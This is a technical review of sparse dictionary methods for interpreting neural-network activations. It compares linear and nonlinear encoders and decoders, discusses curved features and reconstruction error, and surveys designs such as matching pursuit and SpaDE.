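# Nonlinear encoders and decoders in sparse dictionaries and their interpretive costs

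## Linear dictionaries and what changes when a part becomes nonlinear

A sparse dictionary is a tool for studying the inside of a neural network. At each layer, the network represents each token of text or patch of an image as a vector of numbers, called an activation. The dictionary rewrites that vector as a longer list of numbers, called a code, in which nearly every entry is zero. The hope is that each nonzero entry stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a legital citation. A trained encoder turns the activation into the code, and a trained decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the activation. In the standard design the decoder is linear, so each nonzero entry adds one fixed vector, scaled by the entry's value. Some researchers have replaced the encoder, the decoder or both with more flexible functions, to recover the code more accurately or to capture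 curved structure in activation space.

### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

Neurons, the single coordinates of an activation, are often poor units to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which the layer stores more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions, so the features have to share coordinates. A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

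Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition on purpose by training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were often present together, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. These directions interfere, since a reading taken along one feature's direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. Rare features are seldom present together, so interference stays low.

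This picture rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In Elhage and colleagues' version, an activation breaks down into features that can be understood separately, each with a direction. If features with directions w₁, w₂, … have the values f₁, f₂, …, the activation is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …. The features may be complicated functions of the input, but the step from feature values to activation is linear. The main argument for the hypothesis is that networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction.

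*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The weak version is hard to refute. Counterexamples to the strong version include the circles on which some language models place the days of the week, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues tested by intervention in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of the toy-model paper, conceded that the paper's wording had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add and scale as vectors do. Olah regards the second claim as deeper. A circular feature can satisfy it if its contribution adds to everything else and a stronger instance lies further out along the same ray.

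*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that the network represents linearly from features that a linear map can recover. The distinction also applies to dictionaries, where the choice of decoder reflects an assumption about how features combine into an activation, and the choice of encoder reflects an assumption about how to recover them.

### The standard sparse autoencoder

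The usual sparse dictionary is a sparse autoencoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give its basic form, which in lighter notation is:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation, a vector of d numbers, and z is the code, a vector of n numbers, with n usually far larger than d. The encoder weights E form an n × d matrix and the decoder weights D a d × n matrix. The vector b is an offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The vector c shifts the point at which each entry of the code rises above zero, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, which is active when it is nonzero. The output x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to lower the loss

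‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between activation and reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and λ sets how much accuracy training will give up for a sparser code. One loophole needs closing. Training could halve every latent, double every column of D, and so cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction at all. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, block this by fixing the length of the dictionary vectors.

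As a side effect, the penalty pulls active latents towards zero too. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each activation, a rule known as top-k. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and leaves any value above it unchanged. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU for a set of dictionaries trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. These variants change how the code becomes sparse, but the decoder is still a matrix and an offset.

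### How researchers score a dictionary

Reconstruction error is ‖x − x̂‖² averaged over many activations. Researchers often divide it by the error of always guessing the mean activation, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the guess. One minus this ratio is the fraction of variance explained. A small error in activation space can still matter to the network, so researchers also feed the reconstruction back into the running model and measure how much its predictions worsen. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents, its loss rose to the level expected from a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

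L0 is the average number of active latents per activation. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents to L0 values of 80 and 160, so on average at most around one latent in a hundred is active. Allowing more active latents generally lowers the reconstruction error, so comparing two designs is informative only at similar L0.

Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents were dead. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In the 16-million-latent dictionary, this left 7% dead. The nominal size of a dictionary can therefore be a poor measure of how much of it is in use.

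The fourth measure, the automated interpretability score, tests how well an explanation of a latent's meaning predicts its activity. Bills and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2023. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a latent explained as the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one explained as legal terms and court cases scored 0.19.

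An explanation can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that becomes active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a more troubling result from Korznikov and colleagues. Dictionaries whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values, or whose decoder could move only slightly from them, scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe when a latent is active, but it is weak evidence that training found directions the network uses.

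### What a linear decoder guarantees

Write d₁, …, dₙ for the columns of D. The reconstruction then becomes

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

which is the form in which Bricken and colleagues present the whole method. Three useful properties follow from it.

Apart from the constant b, the reconstruction is a sum of terms that each depend on a single latent. Setting latent i to zero therefore removes exactly zᵢdᵢ, whatever other latents are active.

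Each latent also has a fixed direction. A latent for French text adds a vector in the same direction whether the text is a recipe or a court judgment, and only the vector's length varies.

The direction can also be read from the weights, since it is a column of D. One can inspect it or compare it with a later layer's input weights without running the model, and several attribution methods rely on this.

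These properties can come apart. Suppose a decoder computes b + g₁(z₁) + … + gₙ(zₙ), where each gᵢ traces a curve as its latent grows. The sum is still additive, but a latent's part now changes direction with the latent's strength. A product of latents does more damage. Take

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₁z₂e

with both latents equal to 1. Switching off the first removes d₁ + e, and switching off the second removes d₂ + e. Add up the two losses and e appears twice, although the reconstruction contained it once. The vector z₁z₂e is an interaction term: it depends on both latents jointly, and nothing in the formula assigns it to either.

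Even with a linear decoder, the guarantees cover only the dictionary itself. Later layers of the network are nonlinear, so the same added vector can affect the output differently in different contexts. A good reconstruction also doesn't confirm that the network builds its activations as a linear sum of the dictionary's features. Shi and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder returns a reconstruction even when the features break its assumptions. For example, three decoder directions set 120° apart in a plane can reproduce every point on a circle exactly, with at most two active at a time, but no single latent corresponds to the position on the circle.

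### Four combinations of encoder and decoder

The standard encoder is already nonlinear because it applies a threshold, which can make it recover features much more accurately than a linear encoder would. Shi and colleagues show this with two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, that the network stores as a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Estimating the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) gives the right answer unless both are present, in which case they cancel. These estimates explain 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear estimates explain half, however rare the features are.

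A "nonlinear encoder" therefore means one that computes more than the standard linear-threshold encoder, which applies one linear map and a bias, then a threshold such as ReLU or top-k. It may be a network with a hidden layer, or an iterative solver that picks a latent, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on what remains. In the theoretical results that Shi and colleagues collect, a single linear map that must recover any k active features needs a layer whose width grows roughly as k², while sparse optimisation needs only a width that grows roughly as k, up to a logarithmic factor. Early work still kept the encoder simple, partly from a worry that a stronger one would find features the network itself cannot access.

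| Encoder | Decoder | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-threshold | Linear | The reconstruction is additive, each latent has a fixed direction, and the weights alone give that direction. |
| Nonlinear | Linear | All three properties hold, because they depend only on the decoder, but a latent's value no longer comes from one weighted sum of the activation's entries. |
| Linear-threshold | Nonlinear | None of the three holds in general, although each latent still gets its value from one weighted sum and a threshold. |
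| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | None of the three holds in general, and the rule that makes a latent active is no longer a weighted sum and a threshold either. |

Changing the encoder alters which latents are active and how strongly, but an active latent still contributes to the reconstruction exactly as before. Changing the decoder alters that contribution itself. The direction in which the reconstruction moves when a latent increases slightly may then depend on the latent's current value and on the other active latents, so finding it requires data. The table includes the qualifier "in general" because a restricted decoder can keep some of the properties that an arbitrary network loses. For example, the sum of curves above keeps additivity.

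An autoencoder's decoder does not have to be linear. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines an autoencoder as an encoder and a decoder, each of which may be any neural network, trained to reconstruct the input. It cites work from 2006 on compression, one classic application. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on images in the early 2010s, years before anyone applied them to large language models. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) gives the textbook geometric reason for nonlinearity. A linear autoencoder recovers the same flat subspace as principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions of greatest variance, while a nonlinear one can follow a curved surface. The linear decoder in interpretability work is a modelling choice motivated by the linear representation hypothesis.

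A linear decoder also makes a low L0 a real constraint, because k active latents can reach only the flat k-dimensional space that their directions span. Gao and colleagues note the exception, a dictionary of infinite width with one active latent per activation, which reconstructs perfectly by giving every point its own latent but reveals no structure. A flexible enough nonlinear decoder can do nearly the same with a single latent. Within any bounded region of activation space, a long enough continuous curve passes arbitrarily close to every point. The latent can record the position along that curve, and the decoder can turn the position back into a vector. L0 is then 1, no latent is dead, and the reconstruction error is close to zero, but the latent means nothing. A decoder of realistic size will fall well short of this extreme, but the more flexible it is, the less a low L0 and a low reconstruction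 error indicate about whether the latents are worth interpreting.

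## Finding out whether the linear decoder is the problem

Several faults can make a dictionary reconstruct activations poorly or give it latents that seem to describe fragments of a concept. A researcher may suspect the linear decoder, especially when the concept is cyclical, such as the day of the week, because its values lie along a curve and every decoder direction is straight. But a linear decoder can still represent a curve by using several latents.

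### What a circle costs

Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, with all angles equally likely. The dictionary has eight decoder directions, 45° apart, and one latent may be active at a time. The nearest direction is then never more than a = π/8 (22.5°) away. If the activation lies at angle t from that direction, the best value for the latent is cos t. The part left over has length sin t, so its squared length is sin² t. Averaging over all t between −a and a gives

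1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a) ≈ 0.05

Each activation has squared length 1, so about 5% of it goes unexplained. With sixteen directions, 1.3% goes unexplained. For small a, the formula is close to a²/3, so doubling the number of directions cuts the error to about a quarter.

The alternative is to allow two latents to be active at once. Four decoder directions, plus and minus each axis, then reproduce the circle exactly. The point at angle θ has coordinates cos θ and sin θ, and the latents ReLU(cos θ), ReLU(−cos θ), ReLU(sin θ) and ReLU(−sin θ) recover both, with at most two active at any angle. The standard encoder can compute all four, but no single latent determines the angle.

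A nonlinear decoder can reconstruct points on the unit circle from one latent z, which holds the angle, by outputting (cos z, sin z). However, the angle has to jump from just under 2π back to 0 somewhere on the circle, even though the activations on either side of the jump are neighbours. An encoder made of continuous functions cannot make this jump. The difference between its outputs at opposite points changes sign over half a turn, so some pair of opposite points must have the same output. Those points are a distance of 2 apart, but the decoder has the same input for both, so its error on at least one of them must be 1 or more. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) analyses this one-latent autoencoder. It argues that the gradient of the encoder's output with respect to its weights should vanish near the jump, which would make the error there hard to correct by training.

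A second problem is that in a sparse dictionary, a latent at zero already means the concept is absent. If zero is also an angle, such as Monday's, the decoder must give the same output for a text that mentions Monday and one that mentions no weekday. A designer can leave a gap between zero and the lowest angle, but a penalty on the latent's size tends to shrink the gap. The penalty is also larger for Sunday than for Monday, because Sunday's angle is larger.

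| Decoder | Latents | Active at once | Squared length unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, evenly spaced directions | 4 | 1 | 18% |
| Linear, evenly spaced directions | 8 | 1 | 5% |
| Linear, evenly spaced directions | 16 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Linear, plus and minus each axis | 4 | at most 2 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, one latent for the angle | 1 | 1 | 0, except near the break |

A linear decoder therefore needs either more latents or a less sparse code to handle curvature, but it can still reconstruct every point on the curve. Shi and colleagues likewise say that, for curved features in general, a finer approximation may need more directions, but curvature alone does not establish a minimum error. They add that the circles researchers have found for days, months and years lie in planes, which a few decoder directions can span.

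### How trained dictionaries cover curves

The solution that training finds depends on the loss and the data. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU dictionaries with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a unit circle. The loss fell slightly as the number of latents grew, because the larger dictionaries placed many directions around the circle, each active on a short arc. The penalty on the sum of the latents helps explain this. If the latents point along the positive and negative directions of each axis, their activations sum to |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages about 1.27, while a single well-aligned latent needs an activation of only about 1.

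But when the activations also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which corresponds to the plus-and-minus-axes solution. This is probably because a threshold on a projection does not separate length from direction. For example, a vector of length 2 at 60° to a decoder direction has the same projection as a vector of length 1 along it. Michaud and colleagues consider varying length the more realistic case. They found the same plateau with JumpReLU but did not test top-k, which might behave differently because it compares latents with one another.

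On a real language model, dictionaries find neither solution cleanly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two ideal ways to cover a curved feature. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the flat space that contains the curve, roughly as the four axis directions do for the circle. In shattering, each latent is active on its own stretch of the curve, as with the eight directions. They use "dilution" for the fragmented mixture of the two, in which several latents are active at each point, their stretches overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

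They first tested these ideas on synthetic activations in 128 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of four shapes drawn from a set of 48, which included circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices. They trained top-k dictionaries of 512 latents on these activations, with k between 3 and 25. For each shape, they selected the few decoder directions that best explained its contribution, roughly as many as the dimensions it spans. They set all other latents to zero and measured how much of the shape the selected latents reconstructed. The selected latents captured the shapes best near k = 4. At low k, unrelated shapes shared the same latents, while at high k many redundant latents were active at each point.

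The team ran the language-model test on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that varied only a person's age, a temperature, a weekday or a year produced activations along smooth and often curved paths. Moving an activation along such a path changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the paths affect its output. The team then examined dictionaries of five designs. Most had about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and all explained more than 85% of the variance. Recovering a curve took considerably more latents than the number of dimensions it spans, which indicates dilution. On the curve for years, some latents were active only for years ending in a particular digit, and others tracked the decade.

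Goodfire's plain-language account of its own research, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives temperature as an example. A latent labelled "cold weather" is active at one end of the curve, and one labelled "extreme heat" is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a researcher who saw only one would not learn that the model has a temperature scale.

Dilution makes dictionaries harder to interpret, but it is weaker evidence against the decoder, because a linear decoder can represent the capture solution. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised sparse solver will find this solution if a small group of decoder directions spans the right space, the directions are far enough from parallel, and the reconstruction error is low. However, the training loss rewards only accuracy and sparsity, not covering a curve with a small, orderly group of latents. The dictionaries were also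 trained on general text, in which any one of these concepts may be uncommon, whereas most of the tests used templated prompts about a single concept.

### Error that a linear map cannot predict

The other reason to suspect the decoder is reconstruction error that persists as the dictionary grows. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector e = x − x̂ of publicly released dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations and used 150,000 of them to fit the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation:

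e ≈ Bx + constant

They called the predicted part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. On the other 97,000 activations, the prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary, which they summarise as about half. Shi and colleagues caution that these figures are averages over the error's coordinates, so they may differ from the share of its total variance.

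If a dictionary has no latent for some feature, and the feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to the others, its contribution would stay in the error, and a linear map could predict it from the activation. Wider dictionaries should be missing fewer latents, and the linearly predictable share of their error was indeed smaller.

Nonlinear error behaved differently. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, at a fixed L0, it remained a roughly constant fraction of the activations' variance while dictionary size grew by orders of magnitude. In other layers it shrank somewhat. Allowing more active latents also reduced it. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the total unexplained variance with the curve

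0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. The curve gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That floor lies beyond the widths they measured, and Shi and colleagues point out that it describes one fitted trend and is not a proven limit on all methods.

Engels and colleagues tried two remedies. They replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an iterative solver, and left the decoder and L0 unchanged. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. They had more success predicting the error from dictionaries trained on the earlier components that feed into the layer. These dictionaries explained between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, but at most about 10% of the total error.

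### Why "nonlinear error" need not come from curves

An encoder's threshold can cause nonlinear error even when the features are linear, because "nonlinear" here describes only how the error depends on the activation. Suppose the activation is fd, a single feature along a fixed direction d, with its value f spread evenly between 0 and 1. The dictionary has exactly the right decoder direction, but its latent becomes active only when f exceeds 0.5. The error is then fd below the threshold and zero above it. The best linear prediction explains 20% of the variance of this error, so the other 80% counts as nonlinear.

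The regression can also misclassify a curved feature. If a dictionary misses a circle completely, and the circle's plane is perpendicular to everything else, the error is the activation's projection onto that plane. Projection is linear, so the regression counts the whole circle as linear error.

A partly covered circle leaves nonlinear error. With eight directions and one active latent, the best linear prediction accounts for only about 5% of the error. But this error falls about fourfold each time the number of directions doubles, whereas the nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers stayed level as latents were added. If curves cause the error there, most of the added latents must represent other features.

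Engels and colleagues instead suggest that most nonlinear error is "introduced" error, which arises when the dictionary gets the direction or value of a learned feature slightly wrong. The rest of the error in their model comes from features the dictionary has not learned and a dense component that no sparse code can represent. To test their estimates, they treated one dictionary's reconstructions as the true activations, so that every feature was a known straight direction. They then added random noise either to these activations or to the dictionary's reconstructions of them. Their estimate of introduced error, which is based on the nonlinear part of the error, correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the reconstructions and 0.14 with the noise in the activations, so nonlinear error appeared even in data built entirely from straight directions.

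The dense component, which could include curved features, noise or both, remains a possible source. Engels and colleagues also trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The dictionary for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five points lower on automated interpretability. This result fits their view that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned linear features, but it does not show whether that part contains noise, curved features or both.

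Training data also affect the split. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU dictionaries on Gemma 2 activations from medical questions and answers. The decoders were still linear, but the dictionaries explained 15–20% more variance than comparable general-purpose ones, and the remaining error was less linearly predictable. A larger nonlinear share of the error can be a sign of improvement, because a better dictionary removes the linear error first.

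### Checks to run before changing the decoder

The first step is to train a wider linear dictionary at the same L0, or to use one from a public set. If the error keeps falling, the old dictionary had too few latents. The improvement still needs inspection, because the new latents may only cover a few common curved features more finely. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one common curved feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million learned only 3 million features. In a real dictionary, this crowding should produce many nearly parallel decoder directions. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, they found at most 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means parallel. In the one dictionary they investigated closely, those neighbours were dead. A dictionary for an image model had more near-parallel pairs, but these may just be duplicates.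 Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries waste latents on curved features.

A separate run at a higher L0 is also useful. On the circle, a second active latent removes the error. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that L0 is too low in many common dictionaries, which causes latents to mix correlated features. If the concept being studied belongs to a narrow field, the medical results suggest retraining on text from that field as well.

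The next test, which requires no training, keeps the decoder and replaces the encoder with an iterative solver at the original L0. A large drop in error would mean that the decoder already allowed better codes but the encoder failed to find them, which is called the amortisation gap. The improvement on Gemma was only 3–5%, so a better search with the existing decoder would have left most of the error in those dictionaries.

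The last check is to look for curves among the dictionary's existing latents. Similarity between decoder directions is a poor guide to which latents belong together, because latents that span a plane may be perpendicular, and those on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents, using three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The concepts were separated most clearly by how often one latent is active when another is, and by an Ising model, which estimates how strongly activity in one latent favours or suppresses activity in another after accounting for all the rest. Suppression helps identify groups because latents that cover different stretches of the same curve tend not to be active together.

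The test on nine latents was small, but when the team applied the Ising method to a full dictionary, it recovered the known structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Plotting the activations after projecting them onto the space spanned by a group's decoder directions showed the known curves more faithfully than plotting the latents' values. Once a curve is found, it is worth moving an activation along it while the model runs to check whether the output changes, because a curve with no effect on the output is a poor reason to change the decoder.

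If a group of latents traces a curve that matters, the linear dictionary already contains that curve, and interpreting the latents together may be enough. Bhalla and colleagues regard this as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct. A nonlinear decoder would then serve to replace many overlapping latents with one or two coordinates. The case for a nonlinear decoder is weaker if the error persists and no group traces a curve.

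## Choosing a stronger encoder while keeping the decoder linear

A dictionary with exactly the right decoder directions can still produce the wrong code, because overlapping directions interfere with one another and a single linear map followed by a threshold cannot always remove the interference. A stronger encoder can remove more of it while each latent keeps its fixed decoder direction.

### How the right dictionary gives the wrong code

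A decoder could have three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, with non-negative latents and at most two active at once. Every point in the plane then has exactly one code, because it lies either on one of the directions or between two neighbouring ones.

Suppose the encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each direction and applies ReLU. Any two of these directions have an inner product of −1/2, so each active latent lowers the pre-ReLU values of the other two.

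| True code | Readings along the three directions | Code after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| (1, 3, 0) | −1/2, 5/2, −2 | (0, 5/2, 0) |

The second code has the right latents but the wrong values, and the third misses a latent. Doubling the encoder weights would correct the second row but make the first wrong.

The right code is still easy to compute by subtracting the smallest of the three readings from all of them, then multiplying by 2/3. The readings 1/2, 1/2 and −1 become 3/2, 3/2 and 0, and then 1, 1 and 0. This rule adjusts each latent's value based on the other readings, which a linear-threshold encoder cannot do. Top-k compares latents only to select which ones to keep, and it doesn't change the values of those it keeps.

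### The amortisation-gap theorem

Training optimises the encoder, which then produces each code in one pass. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and the amortisation gap is how far the resulting code falls short of the best sparse code for the same decoder. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a linear-threshold encoder always has such a gap when the dictionary has more features than dimensions.

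Their theorem concerns N features, of which at most K are active, with K at least 2. A linear map packs them into M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but at least K log(N/K). The map must also roughly preserve the lengths of sparse codes, a condition called the restricted isometry property. A good solver can recover the codes in this regime, according to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. The theorem states that a linear-threshold encoder cannot recover all of them.

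The proof assumes a perfect encoder and derives a contradiction. Multiplying the encoder weights by the decoder matrix gives an N × N matrix A, which maps the true code to the values just before the threshold. When only feature i is active, with value 1, the i-th of these values must be 1. If feature j is also active with value 1, the i-th value becomes 1 + Aᵢⱼ, but it must still be 1, so Aᵢⱼ is zero. The same holds for every pair, so A is the identity matrix, which has rank N. But A maps the code through an activation with only M dimensions, so its rank cannot exceed M, which is smaller than N.

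Adding a bias does not fix the encoder. Replacing ReLU with top-k or JumpReLU does not fix it either, provided the features can take a range of values. Top-k and JumpReLU leave the values they keep unchanged, so each of those values must already equal the feature's own value before the threshold, whatever else is active.

The K log(N/K) condition describes how the required width scales but does not guarantee that a particular code is unique. Two codes with K active latents each can differ in 2K places. If latents may have either sign, uniqueness therefore requires every set of 2K decoder directions to be linearly independent, which is possible only when M is at least 2K. The main synthetic experiments of O'Neill and colleagues use N = 16, M = 8 and K = 3, so M exceeds 2K = 6.

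The picture that illustrates their theorem does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. It projects three features, two of them active, into two dimensions, but recovering signed codes would need four. With directions 120° apart, for example, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) give the same activation. The picture can still show the rank limit, since the values before the threshold lie in a plane within three-dimensional space. A better encoder could solve the pictured problem only if latents cannot be negative and the three directions surround the origin, as in the example above.

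The theorem also does not establish how large the gap is, so the gain from a stronger encoder has to be measured experimentally. The theorem requires exact recovery of every possible sparse code, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier results in which a single pass recovers most randomly drawn codes with high probability.

### The main designs

The simplest change is to add a hidden layer between the activation and the code. One is enough in the 120° example. If the readings are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the first latent is ReLU(⅔(r₁ − min(r₂, r₃))), and hidden ReLU units can compute the minimum. A wide enough layer can approximate any continuous rule, so in principle it can detect a concept of almost any shape, but it has to learn the rule from data. A quadratic encoder, which includes products of the activation's entries as extra terms, is a more restricted alternative.

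Iterative sparse coding has no trained encoder. It starts with a code of zeros for each activation and computes the residual, the part of the activation the code does not yet explain. It changes each latent by a small multiple of the inner product between the residual and that latent's decoder direction, then shrinks every latent slightly and sets any negative ones to zero. Repeating these steps lowers the sum of the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Once one latent explains part of the activation, little of that part remains in the residual for the others. FISTA is a fast version of this procedure. Training updates the dictionary as well as the codes. The method still looks for concepts that lie along directions, but it can find a concept even when interference distorts the activation's inner product with that concept's direction.

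Inference-time optimisation, which researchers tried on Gemma, replaces the encoder with a solver only after training. This is the easiest option to test on a public dictionary, but the weaker encoder has already influenced the decoder directions.

Matching pursuit builds the code one latent at a time. At each step, it finds the decoder direction with the largest inner product with the residual, adds that inner product to the corresponding latent, and subtracts the latent's new contribution from the residual. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates the original work's guarantees that after each step the residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen and the squared error falls. When the true code in the 120° example is (1, 1, 0), the two latents reach 0.5 and 0.75 after two steps, and 0.875 and about 0.94 after four. Orthogonal matching pursuit reaches the exact values after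 two steps because it refits all the chosen latents at every step.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, used matching pursuit as the encoder during training. They designed it for hierarchies in which parent and child concepts have perpendicular directions but siblings may overlap. Subtracting the parent makes the child easier to find in the residual. They tested this on 20 synthetic concepts, consisting of 11 parents and nine children, with three children under each of three parents. The ReLU dictionary and a top-k variant mixed parents into the directions for their children. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the similarity between siblings, except when that similarity was high.

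On four vision models, the design also explained more variance than the others at comparable L0. Costa and colleagues suggest that it may capture some of the error that standard dictionaries leave behind, but they call this evidence indirect. They do not claim the design is better in general. It makes a greedy choice at each step, and it may work poorly for concepts without a hierarchy.

SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, replaces directions in the encoder with reference points. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, give each latent a learned point wᵢ in activation space and compute the code as

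z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², …, −λ‖x − wₙ‖²)

Here λ is a scale factor. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every entry and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining entries sum to 1. A latent is therefore active only when the activation is close enough to its point, relative to the other latents' points. This suits concepts that form compact regions, including regions that a flat boundary can't separate from the rest. On a curved feature, each latent would tend to cover one stretch, so position along the curve would still be spread over many latents.

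The constraint on the sum also changes how to interpret the code, because it makes the reconstruction, apart from the offset, a weighted average of the decoder's vectors. A latent therefore cannot grow without limit to represent stronger instances of a concept, and raising one latent without changing the others produces a code that the encoder cannot output.

The number of active latents matters too, because some concepts span more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters spanning 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. Top-k explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other designs adjusted how many latents they used. Another test, in two dimensions, included a cluster that no straight line could isolate. On that cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of at most about 0.5, while SpaDE scored 1. F1 combines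 the share of a latent's activations that belong to the concept with the share of the concept that the latent covers.

| Encoder | When a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU | The activation lies on one side of a flat boundary | Concepts that one flat boundary separates from the rest |
| Top-k | Its reading is among the k largest | Concepts that differ in angle and span similar numbers of dimensions |
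| Hidden layer | A learned nonlinear rule gives a positive value | Almost any shape, given enough width and data |
| Iterative sparse coding | Its direction helps to explain the activation sparsely | Overlapping directions in a good dictionary |
| Matching pursuit | Its direction best matches the residual at some step | Hierarchies with perpendicular levels |
| SpaDE | The activation is relatively close to its reference point | Compact regions, including ones without a flat boundary |

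The SpaDE experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, such as clusters, parts of speech and image classes. Hindupur and colleagues note that patterns of joint activity may differ when concepts overlap. They also warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised. In the two-dimensional test, SpaDE split one cluster into smaller groups.

An encoder can also use information from outside the activation. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trained an encoder that also takes neighbouring image patches as input. This suits concepts that extend over several patches, as objects usually do. Concept recovery improved in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but the dictionary reconstructed fine spatial detail less accurately. A latent in this design may be active at a patch partly because of what neighbouring patches contain.

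### Results when the right answer is known

Synthetic data let researchers study the encoder separately from the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues generated codes with three of 16 features active and projected them into eight dimensions. They matched each learned latent to a true feature and averaged the absolute correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order, sign and scale. They drew the nonzero values from a normal distribution, so about half should be negative. An encoder that ends in ReLU cannot output negative values, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores.

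With the true codes as training targets, only the encoder had to be trained. The widest hidden-layer encoder, with 1,024 hidden units, scored about 0.1 higher than the linear-threshold encoder. The gap grew slightly in a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. The hidden-layer encoders needed more computation to outscore the linear-threshold encoder, but the amount needed was similar at every width.

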